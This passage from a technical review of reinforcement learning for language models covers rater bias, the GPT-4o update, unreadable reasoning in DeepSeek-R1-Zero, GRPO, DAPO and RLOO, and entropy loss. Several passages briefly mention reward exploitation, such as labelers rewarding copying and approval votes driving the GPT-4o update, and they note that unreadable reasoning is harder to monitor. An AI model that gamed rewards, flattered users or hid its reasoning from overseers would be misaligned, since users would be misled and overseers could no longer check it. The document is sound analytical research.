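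The early researchers were not always stricter. Kiegeland and Kreutzer used BLEU as both the reward and the test. That was defensible because they wanted to know whether a policy follows its reward, but it did not show whether the translations were better. Using one metric for both would be much harder to justify in a paper that claimed to improve translation.

Whether OpenAI forgot a lesson about user approval depends on what the lesson was. Star ratings on eBay gave developers practically no information about quality, whereas the votes OpenAI used for GPT-4o gave some. A developer who remembered the eBay study would check whether the votes correlated with quality, and GPT-4o's votes might well have passed that check.

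OpenAI's own testers had warned it about the update, and the company misjudged the evidence it already had when it launched anyway. Nothing in its account suggests that knowing the older research would have changed the decision.

Researchers who continued the early work applied its lesson about raters. After Ziegler's labelers rewarded copying, Stiennon's group at OpenAI trained its labelers closely, and Ouyang's group tested InstructGPT with people who had produced none of its training data. Other groups applied the lesson less consistently. Kirk and colleagues reviewed 50 papers on steering large language models with feedback. Almost all relied on crowd workers, and papers that aimed for "high-quality" output seldom discussed whether people agreed on what that meant. Most comparison tasks also gave raters no way to say that neither text was good.

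Better instructions for labelers would not have prevented every later bias. Length bias, for example, can also come from taking a reasonable preference too far (see the section on brittleness).

### Unreadable text

DeepSeek-R1-Zero's reasoning drifted from ordinary language much as the early agents' messages had, and DeepSeek-AI used similar remedies. The similarity is weak evidence that one group learned from another, since anyone who sees unreadable text is likely to try training on readable text.

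DAPO found a cause that the early agents did not have. GRPO averages the training loss within each answer before averaging across answers, so every answer has the same weight regardless of its length. A token in a 10,000-token answer counts a hundredth as much as a token in a 100-token answer. Very long answers often contained gibberish and repetition, so the penalty for each bad token was tiny. Giving every token equal weight made training more stable and stopped the unhealthy growth in length, but raised the competition score by only one point.

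Developers may also accept some drift on purpose. Blocking English words made one model worse at mathematics problems in Chinese, so enforcing ordinary language can reduce performance. The early agents had to make sense to people because people were their intended partners. A reasoning model can still give its user a readable answer after unreadable reasoning, although that reasoning is harder to monitor.

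### Warnings that stopped applying

Some of the early warnings came from policies that rarely sampled good outputs, which is less of a problem with large pretrained models. REINFORCE failed from random weights in Ranzato's experiments and rarely promoted unlikely tokens in Choshen's simulation, because a policy can't learn from outputs it never samples. A policy that solves a problem once in a thousand attempts has only a 1.6% chance of producing at least one correct answer in a batch of 16, compared with 99.7% for a policy that succeeds three times in ten.

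In 2021, Kiegeland and Kreutzer wrote that their methods would all fail if training began from a randomly initialized model. They saw the most potential for reinforcement learning where a model could pretrain on existing data and then learn from rewards without reference translations, which is close to how RLHF works.

*Back to Basics* (Ahmadian, Cremer and colleagues, 2024) made the fullest case that conditions had changed. PPO adds several protections to REINFORCE, including clipping and a second network that predicts rewards. Researchers designed these for agents that start with little knowledge and learn from very noisy updates. Ahmadian's group argued that RLHF needs few of these protections because it starts from a model that already writes well. In their experiments, REINFORCE-style training did better than both PPO and DPO.

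The method they favoured, REINFORCE leave-one-out (RLOO), itself dates from 2019. It samples K answers to each prompt and uses the average reward of the other answers as the baseline:

A(yᵢ) = r(yᵢ) − average reward of the other K − 1 answers

Suppose four answers earn rewards of 1, 0, 0 and 1. The first answer's baseline is the average of the other three rewards, 1/3, so its advantage is 2/3. The second answer's baseline is 2/3, so its advantage is −2/3. The method needs no second network, and an answer's own reward doesn't affect its baseline.

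Julia Kreutzer, who co-wrote *Back to Basics*, had worked on the eBay ratings, the comparison of ratings with pairwise choices, and the 2021 reply to Choshen. So at least one person who argued for dropping PPO's protections knew the early translation research firsthand.

Later results limit the argument without overturning it. DAPO also started from a pretrained model, but its plain GRPO run scored far below the version with its additions. A good starting model was therefore not enough to make training on long reasoning work well, though this doesn't test RLOO directly because GRPO keeps PPO's clipping.

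Petrenko and colleagues tested the effect on variety more directly. PPO and related methods often update the policy several times on the same batch of answers, which amplifies the loss of entropy. RLOO draws new answers after each update and usually keeps more variety, but can still lose a substantial amount of it.

They also traced part of the loss to rounding, which no 2019 translation study would have helped them find. Common training software stores log-probabilities in a 16-bit format. Rounding makes the ratio between a token's new and old probabilities too large on average, so tokens whose probability is rising hit the upper clipping limit too early, and tokens whose probability is falling hit the lower limit too late. This is the opposite of DAPO's adjustment, which gives unlikely tokens more room to rise. Fixing only the numerical problems produced the best results to date on AppWorld,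 a benchmark of tasks in simulated apps, with 79% on its normal test and 71% on its harder one.

A strong starting model can make the loss of variety worse. Suppose a model gives one answer a probability of 0.8 and another 0.2, and the baseline is the average reward. If the likelier answer is correct, the covariance in the entropy formula is 0.22 and training narrows the policy. If the unlikely answer is correct, the covariance is −0.22 and training at first spreads the probability more evenly. The likelier answer is correct more often in a better model. Such a model can find good answers to learn from, which removes Ranzato's problem, but learning from them pushes it more consistently towards the answers it already preferred.
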